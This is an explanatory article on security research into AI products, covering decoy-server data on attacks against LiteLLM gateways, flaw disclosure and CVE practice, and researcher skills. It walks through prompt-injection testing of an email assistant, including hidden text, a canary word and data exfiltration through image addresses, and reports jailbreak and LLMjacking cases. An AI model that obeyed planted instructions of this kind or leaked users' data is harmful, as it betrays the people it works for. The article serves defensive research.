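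Between 15 April and 24 May 2026, the decoys received 569 requests aimed at LiteLLM's guardrail tester, from eight IP addresses. Of these, 520 were identical and arrived on 15 April, the day LiteLLM released its fix. Each contained harmless code that returned a marker, which would show the sender whether the guessed key worked and whether the server ran submitted code. The attackers were looking for careless installations, and their guesses included `sk-1234`, the example key in LiteLLM's documentation.

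The code for escaping the sandbox came later, in May, from different addresses. One version tried to read all the keys in the gateway's settings, and another ran system commands. Zenity Labs tested both captured programs on a vulnerable version of LiteLLM and confirmed that they worked. Some simpler attempts would have failed because they included the forbidden words in plain text.

Zenity describes this as "active exploitation" within five days of disclosure and sees a "practiced exploit chain" in the progression from probes to commands. The lab's breakdown supports a more modest description. The first probes came five days after disclosure, and the escape attempts came at least three weeks after disclosure. The probes and the later attacks came from different addresses, so different people may have been responsible. Zenity has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger because it builds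 its product's detection rules from this data, but the lab published enough detail to check the claim.

A larger set of attempts used server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. LiteLLM has a function that tests its connection to a model provider. If an attacker replaced the provider's address with his own, the gateway would send him its key. Zenity counted almost 3,000 attempts from more than 20 addresses. LiteLLM had earlier tried to fix this flaw, tracked as CVE-2024-6587, but attackers found a bypass that worked in several later releases.

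These are counts of requests, and one attacker's program can send thousands. They can't show how many real companies lost keys, because a decoy is meant to look vulnerable and a well-run gateway would have rejected `sk-1234`. They also reveal little about careful intruders who target one company without scanning the wider internet. But Zenity's data shows that some people are looking specifically for LiteLLM and know how to exploit it.

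Other companies have seen similar activity. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks on decoys imitating LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other services, in which attackers adapted their tools to each service. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists credential theft and cryptocurrency mining among the results. Microsoft reported activity against a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI systems in its recent investigations. Wiz, Microsoft and Zenity all sell security products, but their separate observations make it unlikely that the attacks on LiteLLM are peculiar to Zenity's decoys.

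### Stealing access to a model

Some attackers only want to use a model, and they may not need a software flaw to do it. Ollama's standard connection has no built-in login, and LiteLLM checks keys only if its owner has set a master key. If the owner exposes either one to the internet without protection, a stranger can enter its address in their own AI tool and use the model. This form of LLMjacking is easier because it requires no stolen cloud credentials.

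Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three people who tried to run hacking or reverse-engineering tools through the lab's decoys in March 2026. One sent a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, an AI agent that tests websites for flaws, and pointed it at a French auction site. He repeatedly told it to retry, which suggests he was watching, but Zenity blocked the attempt. Another connected HexStrike AI, which gives a model access to about 150 hacking tools, but named no target. The third used OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, with instructions not to refuse reverse-engineering work.

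All three used a decoy server without permission. Strix and HexStrike also have legitimate uses in security testing, so Zenity's evidence of harmful intent is strongest for the first person, who had chosen a live target. Such an agent normally sends its full instructions with every request, so the decoy's owner can read what the agent is trying to do, while the owner of the website under attack can see only the traffic that reaches the site.

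Zenity also found a group that had run out of paid credit with its usual providers and was using an exposed server as a backup for its own agents. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers a more organised trade that Pillar Security, an AI security company, found between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. According to Pillar, some people searched for open servers, and others checked and sold the access. As with Zenity's count, the number of sessions doesn't show how many real servers the attackers used.

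### Which older skills carry over?

A SaaS researcher can look for many of these flaws without knowing much about how models work. Obsidian found that LiteLLM users could change their own role, which is a standard permission flaw in business applications. AppOmni's work on ServiceNow centered on how a service identifies which employee is visiting. Ollama lacks a login, and UpGuard found a similar problem in Power Apps, where data was open by default.

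Cloud researchers know which credentials a server can obtain and how an intruder might escape from a container, a package that isolates a program from the rest of its machine. Wiz needed that knowledge to get from one uploaded model to Hugging Face's shared system. The same knowledge is just as useful for investigating attacks. In July, JadePuffer found that its Langflow container could send commands to the program managing all the containers on the machine, and used this to reach the machine itself. A cloud analyst would recognise that route whether or not the container ran AI software.

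Ransomware analysts can use most of their existing methods too. Sysdig unpacked Encforge, worked out how it encrypts files and linked the two attacks through a shared email address. JadePuffer's first attack also resembled the Hive case that Varonis investigated. In both, the intruder entered through an old flaw in an internet-facing server, looked for passwords and then encrypted data.

These specialists have to learn more specific things, such as where a gateway keeps its provider keys, which files contain model weights and how to infer an intruder's plans from captured prompts. An experienced investigator can probably learn much of this one product at a time.

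## What happens when a team reports a flaw in an AI product?

DEVCORE reported flaws in Exchange to Microsoft in January 2021. Microsoft confirmed them in three days and later gave customers a patch to install. Each of these steps can fail when the product is an AI assistant. The researcher may find nobody who accepts the report, the maker may fail to reproduce the attack, and the two may disagree about whether there is anything to fix.

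### Is there anyone to report it to?

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the reporting policies of 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities. All three work at the University of Edinburgh and declare no conflict of interest with the companies. They took their sample from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, including model providers and coding assistants, and left out firms that merely put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they searched bounty platforms, the web and the standard file where websites publish security contacts.

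Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. Just 18% mentioned AI flaws or AI products. Among model providers, 48% did, and only 8% had no channel.

More companies will look at a report of an AI flaw than the 18% suggests. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI. Piao and colleagues counted 115 companies with policies like this, and a researcher can't tell in advance which of them will respond as Cursor did.

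About two thirds of the policies that mention AI include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, compared with 18% of other policies. This promise matters more for a hosted assistant than for software like Exchange, because researchers can't install their own copy and have to attack the company's service. Policies that mention AI are also more thorough in most other respects, so the difference probably reflects the companies' greater experience rather than a special concern for AI researchers.

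It can also be unclear which company should get the report. Many assistants run on another company's model, so the flaw may be in the model, which the assistant's maker doesn't control, and other products may share it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. It found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models could have the same flaw. A researcher who wants every affected company to know must therefore fill in several forms, which have between 7 and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper didn't know which channels existed, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

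### Is it in scope?

A bounty or disclosure policy usually lists the products and the kinds of flaw that the company will consider. To compare these lists, Piao and colleagues extracted all 422 passages about AI from the 48 policies that mention it and sorted them by theme. Two researchers separately coded the same random sample of 100 passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then coded the rest. The table shows how many times policies included or excluded some of the main categories.

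| Kind of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

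The numbers are small, but the top and bottom of the table are far apart. Companies nearly always accept a problem when the policy defines it by its effect on security, such as one customer reading another's data. Their answers vary when the policy names a technique, and they mostly reject reports when the only result is bad text. So a researcher has a better chance reporting that "a stranger's email can make the assistant send out my files" than that "the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection", even if both describe the same attack.

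Eight companies justified exclusions by saying the problem had no demonstrated effect on security, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited problems that nobody could reproduce reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said no patch was possible.

The policies are also changing quickly. Piao and colleagues used archived copies to trace 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty program. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023 and at least twenty did so in 2024, so a researcher can't assume that last year's refusal still stands.

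### When the maker says it isn't a flaw

The claim that a product works as designed is most convincing for jailbreaking. Google excludes jailbreaking partly because it only "impacts a user's own session". The person who gets forbidden text from a chatbot is also the one who reads it, and nobody else's files are at risk. Piao and colleagues compare the chatbot to a spell checker, which nobody expects to refuse to correct an abusive letter. Some forbidden text could help its reader harm other people, but that is a different problem from a break-in, and Google has a separate channel for reports of abuse.

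The same claim is weaker when an outsider supplies the text. The maker can point out that the user gave the assistant permission to read her mailbox, so it stayed within its permissions. Researchers answer that she gave it access to carry out her own requests, not those of anyone who emails her. The makers' own policies largely support this confused-deputy argument, since none of those that mention unauthorized access to data excludes such access.

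Some makers say that the flaw is in the model and has no patch. OpenAI's policy described model security issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and the company sent reports of them to a channel that pays nothing. But Google and Microsoft fixed the GeminiJack and CoSnitch flaws without first having to fix the model. Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its invitation-only bounty to cover even jailbreaks, on the theory that safeguards improve with attention.

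Zenity says that when it reported AgentFlayer, its 2025 attacks on workplace agents, OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches but other companies called the behaviour intended. Zenity sells protection for such agents, so it can profit whether a company fixes a flaw or refuses to. But Perplexity and OpenAI declined a report on agentic browsers from a University of Washington team that had no product to sell.

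Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since the companies' agents differ and an attacker gains little by hijacking one that can't reach private data. But calling the behavior "intended" only settles who is to blame. A customer whose agent has leaked its sales records is in the same position whether the maker calls the cause a flaw or a feature. Microsoft first gave UpGuard much the same answer about Power Apps, then changed the default setting anyway.

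### Can the maker reproduce it?

An engineer who receives a report normally tries the attack first. Reproducing an attack on an AI product takes more information than many researchers think to provide. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. An attack may work in only one of these combinations. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the 12 reporting systems ask only for the model's name or provide an open text box for other details.

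FLARE-AI, a form for reporting AI flaws, begins with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already harmed someone, could a malicious person use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? A "yes" to the last one stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. The form has six required fields and up to about 30 in total.

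The core of a report identifies the system, classifies and describes the flaw, and gives its impact and date. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, how often they work, supporting files and any plan to publish. The reporter can also give a session identifier, which lets the maker find the original conversation in its logs. That could settle whether an attack happened even if nobody can reproduce it. The reporting software can then send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies at once.

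Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers among them used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They had trouble with ambiguous terms and asked for an "unknown" option where they couldn't identify the exact system. They also wanted a short form, while the companies that receive reports wanted more detail, which is why many of the fields are optional. These sessions tested whether people could use the form, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

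Even a complete report may describe an attack that works only some of the time. If an email hijacks an assistant in one run out of ten, an engineer who tries it twice has an 81% chance of seeing it fail both times (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The chance of at least one success in n independent runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65% for ten runs and reaches 90% at 22 runs. An engineer can estimate roughly how long to keep trying if the researcher writes "worked in 3 of 30 attempts," but not from a single screenshot.

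Engineers now have more reason to give up early when they try to reproduce a reported flaw. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum in July on the use of AI to find flaws in software of all kinds. Participants described more duplicate reports, more false alarms and reports of flaws that a model had made up. An engineer who stops after two failed attempts can't tell a real attack that works one time in ten from an invented one.

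### How severe is it?

Most companies rate conventional flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what privileges the attack requires, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly an attack would damage data or service. The answers produce a score from 0 to 10.

People can disagree about those answers even without any difficulty specific to AI. X41 and LiteLLM, for example, disagreed about the privileges needed for the sandbox escape. LiteLLM said an attacker needed an administrator's credential. That may have been right for the escape alone, which is what a CVSS score describes, but it understated the danger to a company whose gateway also had the flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator.

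Flaws in agents are harder to score because the harm depends on what each customer has connected, so the same injection can be a nuisance at one company and an emergency at another. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, is developing a scoring system for this called AIVSS. It starts from the CVSS score and adds ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an agent. According to Spektion, a security company, the calculation also includes a threat multiplier and an adjustment for protections already in place, so the score reflects what the agent can do in a particular environment.

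Because one flaw can have a different score at every company, AIVSS is more useful to a customer deciding what to fix first than to a maker setting a bounty. OWASP's document also includes a caution about ordinal scales, on which the numbers give only an order. A flaw scored 8 is worse than one scored 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so multiplying such numbers can suggest more precision than they have. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026), and Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

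Microsoft publishes its own severity table for common kinds of AI flaw, and Google rates impact and probability. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes whose public prices applied to AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one.

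### Does it get a CVE?

The company that made an AI product often decides whether a flaw in it warrants a CVE identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, an organisation that can issue identifiers has the first opportunity to do so for flaws within its scope, which for a software maker normally means its own products. Some makers apply a "bug bar", a level of risk below which they issue no identifier. However, separate CVE Program guidance recommends issuing one for every public disclosure that meets its criteria, however minor the flaw.

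A researcher who reports a flaw that falls below the threshold for a CVE identifier can appeal. MITRE, the non-profit that runs much of the CVE system, issues identifiers as a last resort. If the maker isn't authorized to issue identifiers and either refuses to request one or doesn't reply, MITRE will consider a request from the researcher. If the maker is authorized and has refused, the researcher must first win a formal dispute, after which the request joins MITRE's ordinary queue. MITRE looks for reasonable evidence that the flaw exists and publishes a record only once the essential details are public, so an appeal is little help to a researcher who wants official recognition before going public.

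It has been unclear which flaws in AI products should get a CVE identifier. A CVE working group on AI, formed in August 2024, surveyed its members on which cases they would give one, and the CVE Program (2025) noted "surprisingly mixed results". According to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, the group's early view was that a prompt injection that only gets past a filter generally shouldn't qualify, but one that exposes personal data can. Zafran, which sells tools for managing security exposures, argues that customers should also worry about weaknesses without a CVE. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, discussed the group's draft guidance that October. By then the group thought that most of the problems arise in applications that use models and few in the models themselves.

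NVIDIA argues similarly that a CVE for an individual model usually has the wrong scope, because the flaw is in the framework or application that loads the model. The company publishes models, so it would benefit from that rule, but it also makes such frameworks and would still have to issue CVEs for them. The examples so far fit the argument. For EchoLeak, which *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) cites as CVE-2025-32711, the affected product is Microsoft 365 Copilot, not the model behind it. The rule works less well for a jailbreak that succeeds against several companies' models, since there may be no single application to name.

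EchoLeak's entry also departs from the catalogue's original purpose. Exchange customers needed an identifier to check whether they had installed the right patch, but Copilot customers had nothing to install, so the entry serves mainly as a public record that the flaw existed.

A CVE record can also classify the type of mistake behind the flaw using MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE has added an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, which draws on outside proposals from 2023. Its name, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", follows the wording of the much older entry for SQL injection. The parallel is slightly misleading, because prompts have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

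CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists only 29 vulnerabilities that cite CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. Trend Micro counted 263 CVEs in agents in 2025 alone. Many of those 263 were probably conventional software flaws, but some records of prompt injection may cite a broader type of weakness, and a search for CWE-1427 would miss them.

### What counts as fixed?

For software that customers install, a fix still comes with a version number, so customers can check whether they have it. CIRCL republishes the record of a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, which a researcher reported through the company's bug bounty. The first range of affected versions in the record runs from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists a command injection flaw in Claude Code that Anthropic fixed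 in version 1.0.20. Hosted assistants usually have no version number to check, so the finder has to repeat the attack to see whether the flaw is fixed.

The number of attempts needed to test a repair depends on the type of repair. If the maker has removed the agent's permission to open private files, a handful of tests is enough, because a permission check returns the same result every time. If the maker has retrained the model or added a filter for malicious text, the team has to repeat the attack many times and can only estimate how often it still works.

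Suppose she repeats the attack 30 times after such a repair and it fails every time. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, the attack could still work almost one time in ten. If it worked one time in ten before the repair, the 30 failures barely distinguish a working repair from luck, since they would occur about 4% of the time even if the repair did nothing.

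The same two formulas give the number of runs for other success rates.

| True success rate | Runs for a 90% chance of seeing the attack work once | Clean runs needed to rule out that rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

A 1% success rate is still worth ruling out, because an attacker who sends 100 such emails has a 63% chance that at least one works. The figures assume that the runs are independent and that the model stays the same throughout, which may not be true if the provider updates its service every few days. They also apply to only one wording of the attack. A paraphrase can have a different success rate, so even 299 runs without a successful attack can't establish that the underlying weakness is gone.

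Coordinated disclosure becomes harder when neither side can say that a flaw is fixed. DEVCORE could set Microsoft a deadline and expect a patch by then. If an AI product's maker only lowers an attack's success rate, or considers the behaviour intended, the finder has no obvious date on which publishing becomes safe. Zenity presented its browser attacks while those on Claude and Atlas reportedly still worked. Zenity's customers and others learned from the talk which accounts to keep away from those browsers, but attackers could also learn what to try.

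## What skills and tools does the work require?

To test an AI product, a researcher traces text from where an outsider can plant it to where data can leave. Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, told CTech that his team studies the product's architecture before attacking it. The team asks where untrusted input enters, what context the model trusts, what permissions it has, what tools it can call and where information can get out.

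### Five questions about one email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their email, searches shared files, manages their calendars and sends replies. To test it, a researcher buys a small subscription, creates accounts for two invented employees and plays the attacker from an outside email address.

A researcher testing an AI email assistant begins by listing every place where an outsider's words can reach the model. These include the body of an email, and may also include attachments, calendar invitations, sender names and linked web pages. Knowledge of web security helps because an email is often a small web page, and can contain white text on a white background that the model receives but a person never sees. To test each route, she sends a harmless instruction from an outside address, such as a request to put the word "heron" in any summary. If "heron"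 appears in a summary, text from that route can steer the assistant.

She needs to understand how models behave so she can find out which text the model will follow. She moves the "heron" line from an email to a shared file and then to a calendar entry, and compares how often it works in each. She also has to learn how the assistant selects emails to read, because a malicious email has no effect until a search retrieves it. An attacker would probably write it to match a common question, such as how to claim expenses.

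Checking an assistant's permissions requires knowledge of identity, the branch of security that deals with who may do what. Many assistants connect to a mailbox through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to another without sharing a password. The application gets a token with a list of permitted actions, such as reading or sending mail, and the researcher compares that list with what the product needs. She also asks one employee's assistant for a file that only another employee can open. If she gets it, the assistant is probably using one powerful account for everybody, and a single hijack could expose the whole company's files.

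For each tool, the researcher checks which inputs the model can fill in and whether a person has to approve the result. An email tool that accepts any address is more dangerous than one that can send only to colleagues. If the assistant can also run code, perhaps to add up a spreadsheet, she needs cloud skills to find out which credentials and networks that code can reach.

Data can leave through outgoing mail or, less obviously, through a picture in the assistant's answer. If the answer can include a picture from any website, an attacker can make the assistant put stolen text into the picture's address. The employee's browser then sends that text to the attacker's server when it loads the picture. Web researchers knew this trick long before AI assistants existed.

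Finally, she puts an invented secret in a test file and sends an email telling the assistant to find the secret and pass it on. If the secret reaches her own server, she has demonstrated a complete attack without touching anyone's data. Levi said one major finding can require knowledge of prompt injection, OAuth, cloud systems, agent behaviour and ordinary application security. When his team finds a vulnerability, it also checks other products for the same design mistake.

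### What carries over and what researchers must learn

A SaaS researcher would already ask most of these questions about an ordinary business application. The new question is which text the model trusts. She also has to stop treating one refusal as conclusive, since a model may comply on a later attempt.

People who have investigated ransomware know what intruders do once inside a system, so they can judge which of an AI assistant's tools an attacker would want. They also know what records an investigation needs and can check whether the product keeps them. They have less practice building attacks that nobody has carried out yet.

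Exploit developers have that practice and are used to working on closed software without its source code. But their usual tools, such as debuggers that display a program's memory, can't show why a hosted model followed instructions in an email. Sinha and colleagues call this opacity, and acknowledge that closed conventional software has some of it too. They also note that common software flaws come from specific mistakes, such as a badly set permission, whereas models often fail in ways nobody predicted.

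The largest new skill for all three groups is designing experiments. To show that an email causes a leak, the researcher also has to run the same task with a harmless email and see how often the assistant still leaks. She starts a new conversation for each run, clears any saved memory, changes one thing at a time and decides beforehand how many runs to do. It also helps to define success as something a program can check, such as the secret arriving at her server.

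Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, test results are much more meaningful when the tester combines them. But *AVISE* (2026), a paper on evaluating the security of AI systems, cites a review which found that most frameworks for testing language models treat each run as an isolated event.

Little of this work requires knowing the mathematics of training a model. That knowledge matters more when the researcher has the model's weights and can calculate which strings of text will break its safeguards. In *Organization Matters*, an interview study by Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), one university researcher described using optimisation algorithms to generate attack prompts this way. Someone testing another company's hosted assistant usually can't do this, because the weights are secret.

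### Three routes into the work

Tamir Ishay Sharbat, Zenity's director of security research, told CTech that he had no security background when he joined the company in early 2024. He had written software since he was 12 but had never found a vulnerability. He came to the subject by trying to make ChatGPT do things it refused to do, and has since spoken twice at Black Hat USA.

Levi spent years as a software developer and led development teams before he became a researcher. When bug bounties became popular about 15 years ago, he began looking for flaws and, by his own account, reached the global top ten for PayPal and Google. He says his development experience helps him see how a whole system fits together and notice risks that other researchers miss.

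Tom Barnea came from defensive security. According to his profile at Tenable, which sells tools for finding security weaknesses, he led forensic investigations for customers at Varonis, the company whose forensics team reconstructed the Hive attack. He now works in Tenable's AI Security group, where he looks for flaws in AI platforms and develops ways to detect attacks on them.

Three success stories are too few to show which route works best, and these come from employers' publicity or from interviews about the companies. They do show that neither a degree in machine learning nor a career in exploit development is required to start. Ishay Sharbat thinks the best discoveries combine traditional security with a deep understanding of AI. He started without a security background, but he joined a company whose co-founder had one.

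A team can cover skills that few of its members have individually. Ofir Ziv is head of research at Tenzai, a start-up that sells an AI hacking agent. He said in CTech's *Tenzai* that his 14 researchers have backgrounds in security, AI and data science, and that several have experience in all three.

### What employers ask for

A newcomer like Ishay Sharbat would not have met the stated requirements for a job that Tenable advertised in 2026. *Senior Security Researcher*, a listing on the Israeli jobs site AllJobs, required at least five years in security research or attack work, published research in cloud or application security, and familiarity with OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. Applicants also needed a strong understanding of AI systems and proven ability to exploit them, but not a machine-learning qualification. The listing didn't name the employer,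 but a later copy identified it as Tenable.

In nearby adverts on the same site, AI skills were optional. One company wanted someone to find flaws in open-source projects and take apart compiled programs, and listed familiarity with AI as a plus. It said the team did research for the company's product and for "PR purposes". An advert for a cloud security manager also listed experience with language-model security as an advantage.

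Job titles can be misleading. The duties in AllJobs' advert for a *SaaS / AI Security Research Team lead* were to study permissions and access in business applications and to use AI to analyse the data, not to attack AI products as the title might suggest. The company said applicants didn't need a machine-learning background. These are a few adverts from Tel Aviv, where many security companies have research teams, so they are examples of what employers ask for, not evidence of how common each requirement is.

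A larger count also shows growing demand for some AI security jobs. The recruitment company CyberSN analysed 235,786 US cybersecurity postings from January to September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* reports that postings for AI security engineers rose by 268.3% on the same months of 2025, while cybersecurity postings as a whole fell by 26.4%. Of ten job functions, only research grew, by 26.1%. CyberSN counts AI security engineers under defence, so many probably protect their employer's own AI systems rather than look for flaws in other companies' products.

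Estimates of how many adverts mention AI differ. CyberSN found that the share barely changed, from 15.1% in 2025 to 14.6% in 2026. The AI Workforce Consortium found that the share of cybersecurity adverts in the G7 countries asking for AI skills doubled from 14.2% to 28.5% in a year, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). Fewer adverts should ask for AI skills than mention AI, so the two groups must have used different samples or definitions. The consortium's findings appear in the *Spotlight report* from Cisco, which sells security products for AI.

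The consortium also found that senior roles grew by 65% and junior ones by only 5.9%. In a Cisco survey cited in the same SC Media article, employers struggled to find junior candidates with hands-on experience of AI agents (49%) or technical depth in cybersecurity (48%). The similar figures are consistent with Ishay Sharbat's view that AI and cybersecurity knowledge belong together.

Workforce surveys show that security jobs are changing, though not necessarily in research. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* reports on 947 respondents, most of them security leaders. Among organisations adding roles, 34% had filled AI security specialist roles. Among those whose roles had changed, 26% reported cuts to threat intelligence analysts and 22% to incident responders. Only 16% of organisations said AI had reduced their total headcount. SANS sells training and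 certificates, so its conclusion that skills matter more than staff numbers suits its business.

A larger survey by ISC2, a membership body that also sells certificates, reached a similar conclusion. In *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), 16,029 respondents put the need for critical skills above the need for more people. ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down* reports that 41% cited AI, which was among the most wanted skills for the second year running. The figure doesn't show which AI skills they meant, which could mean anything from using a chatbot to sort alerts to attacking an agent.

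The occupation still has no agreed definition. Poireault (2026) reports in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* that ISC2 set up a coalition in October 2026 to map careers in AI security.

### Is AI red teaming a kind of cyber red teaming?

How a company trains these people depends partly on whether AI red teaming is a separate profession. Sinha and colleagues argue that it is a specialised form of conventional red teaming, which has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices. They say conventional teams can teach AI teams habits they often lack. One is writing a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what he wants and what he can do. Another is agreeing on rules of engagement before a test, which set out what the testers may attack and who receives the results.

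Opponents reply that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Many model flaws have no known fix, but Sinha and colleagues argue that security teams already live with such flaws outside AI. Nobody has a general fix for Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, or for the weaknesses of the protocol that networks use to direct internet traffic. In both cases, engineers block known attacks and add other layers of protection.

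Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China about what the work was like, which makes their study a useful test of this argument. The interviewees included company testers, contractors, academics and a product manager, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers recruited people who dealt with harm to users and excluded two who tested AI in textile factories, so the sample leans heavily towards harmful content.

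Some of Ren and colleagues' findings support Sinha and colleagues. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the testers gave vague and inconsistent answers, which suggests that many had no clear threat model. Eleven participants also said testing started after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release, when a serious finding is expensive to fix. One contractor's team reached the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors feeding it. Managers ordered the team to stop because they wanted the defenders to win. Written rules of engagement might have helped, although the managers could probably have ignored them.

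Other work in the study has little to do with breaking into systems. One expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether a chatbot would repeat them. Another participant's team consulted psychologists about a therapy assistant, but the psychologists' standard questionnaires confused or annoyed people when an AI system asked the questions. Sinha and colleagues also recommend consulting such experts, though the therapy case suggests that the experts may need to learn how people use AI before their advice helps.

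The people who test models also tend to come from a different background. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 people, of whom 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry. All had studied computer science. Fourteen described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, and seven said they focused on safety or security. The researchers recruited largely through published datasets, which favours academics, but the result fits the claim that AI and conventional red teams developed separately.

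A computer science degree also leaves gaps. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research in which most company red teamers had limited knowledge of linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. Those subjects matter much more for judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful than for showing that an email assistant has leaked a file.

The argument for a merger is therefore strongest for the flaws that security labs usually study, those that give an outsider access to data or actions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise says that elite teams testing AI laboratories need expertise in both conventional security and AI. Large companies had already combined several kinds of testing. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on Microsoft's experience with 100 generative AI products as an example of red teaming that also covers psychological and social harms. Testing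 for that range of harms requires people whom a security lab might never hire.

### Tools for testing and recording

Automated prompt testers send a model many attacks and score the replies for signs that an attack worked. Garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, uses collections of known attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components that let testers build their own, including long conversations in which one model writes the attacker's messages and another judges the replies. To use either tool on the email assistant, the researcher would have to add code that delivers each attack as an email and checks whether the secret reached her server.

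In 2025 Sinha and colleagues found that most AI red-teaming tools were research code, often without regular maintenance, and concentrated on the model rather than the software around it. Conventional testers have large, well-maintained tool collections such as Metasploit and Kali Linux. An unmaintained AI tool may contain only old attack prompts that current models already resist, so finding no vulnerabilities with it is weak evidence of safety. According to *AVISE*, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers many kinds of AI system, but it is hard to learn and depends on researchers adding their own methods.

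Testers have been cautious about automation. Of 15 people Ren and colleagues asked, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Most of them were judging content, and a program can easily miss an insult or a misleading claim. It can check much more reliably whether a secret has arrived at a server.

Inspection tools show what happens between the prompt and the result. An intercepting proxy sits between the browser and the service and displays every request, including settings that don't appear on the page. If an agent runs on the researcher's own computer, she can also record each tool call and the values the model filled in. A hosted assistant makes many of its calls on the provider's servers, where she can't see them, but she can connect a tool of her own and watch what the assistant sends to it.

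A test tenant is a separate customer account in a cloud service, such as one for a small company with two invented employees. It protects real people's data and lets the researcher repeat an attack from the same starting point. Its main weakness is that its settings may differ from those of a real company. If an attack works only because the researcher gave the AI assistant unusual permissions, it is weak evidence that other customers are at risk, so the report should list the settings.

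Some sensors, such as Zenity's decoys, record what real attackers do. To study an attack on an AI product, researchers need the complete prompt, the tool calls and the replies. These records may contain personal information, which the researchers have to protect.

### AI as a research assistant

Many researchers now delegate part of their work to AI. Snyk's *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI* (May 2026) is one researcher's assessment and mainly concerns conventional code. Snyk sells tools that scan code for flaws.

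| Stage of research | How well AI handled it, in the researcher's experience |
|---|---|
| Choosing a subject | Helps with background and related ideas, but a person still has to decide what is worth attacking |
| Reviewing earlier work | Summarises it well and finds some of the gaps |
| Finding flaws | Succeeds with flaws confined to a small part of the code, and often misses those that span distant parts |
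| Proving a flaw | Excellent, and "essentially solved" |
| Reporting and fixing | Writes good drafts and patches, but a person must check them closely |

The strongest results came from jobs that mostly involve writing code. The researcher asked Claude Opus for a fuzzing harness, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. While he made coffee, Claude wrote a working harness that would have taken him at least a day or two. Producing test programs this quickly lets a researcher try ideas that previously weren't worth the effort.

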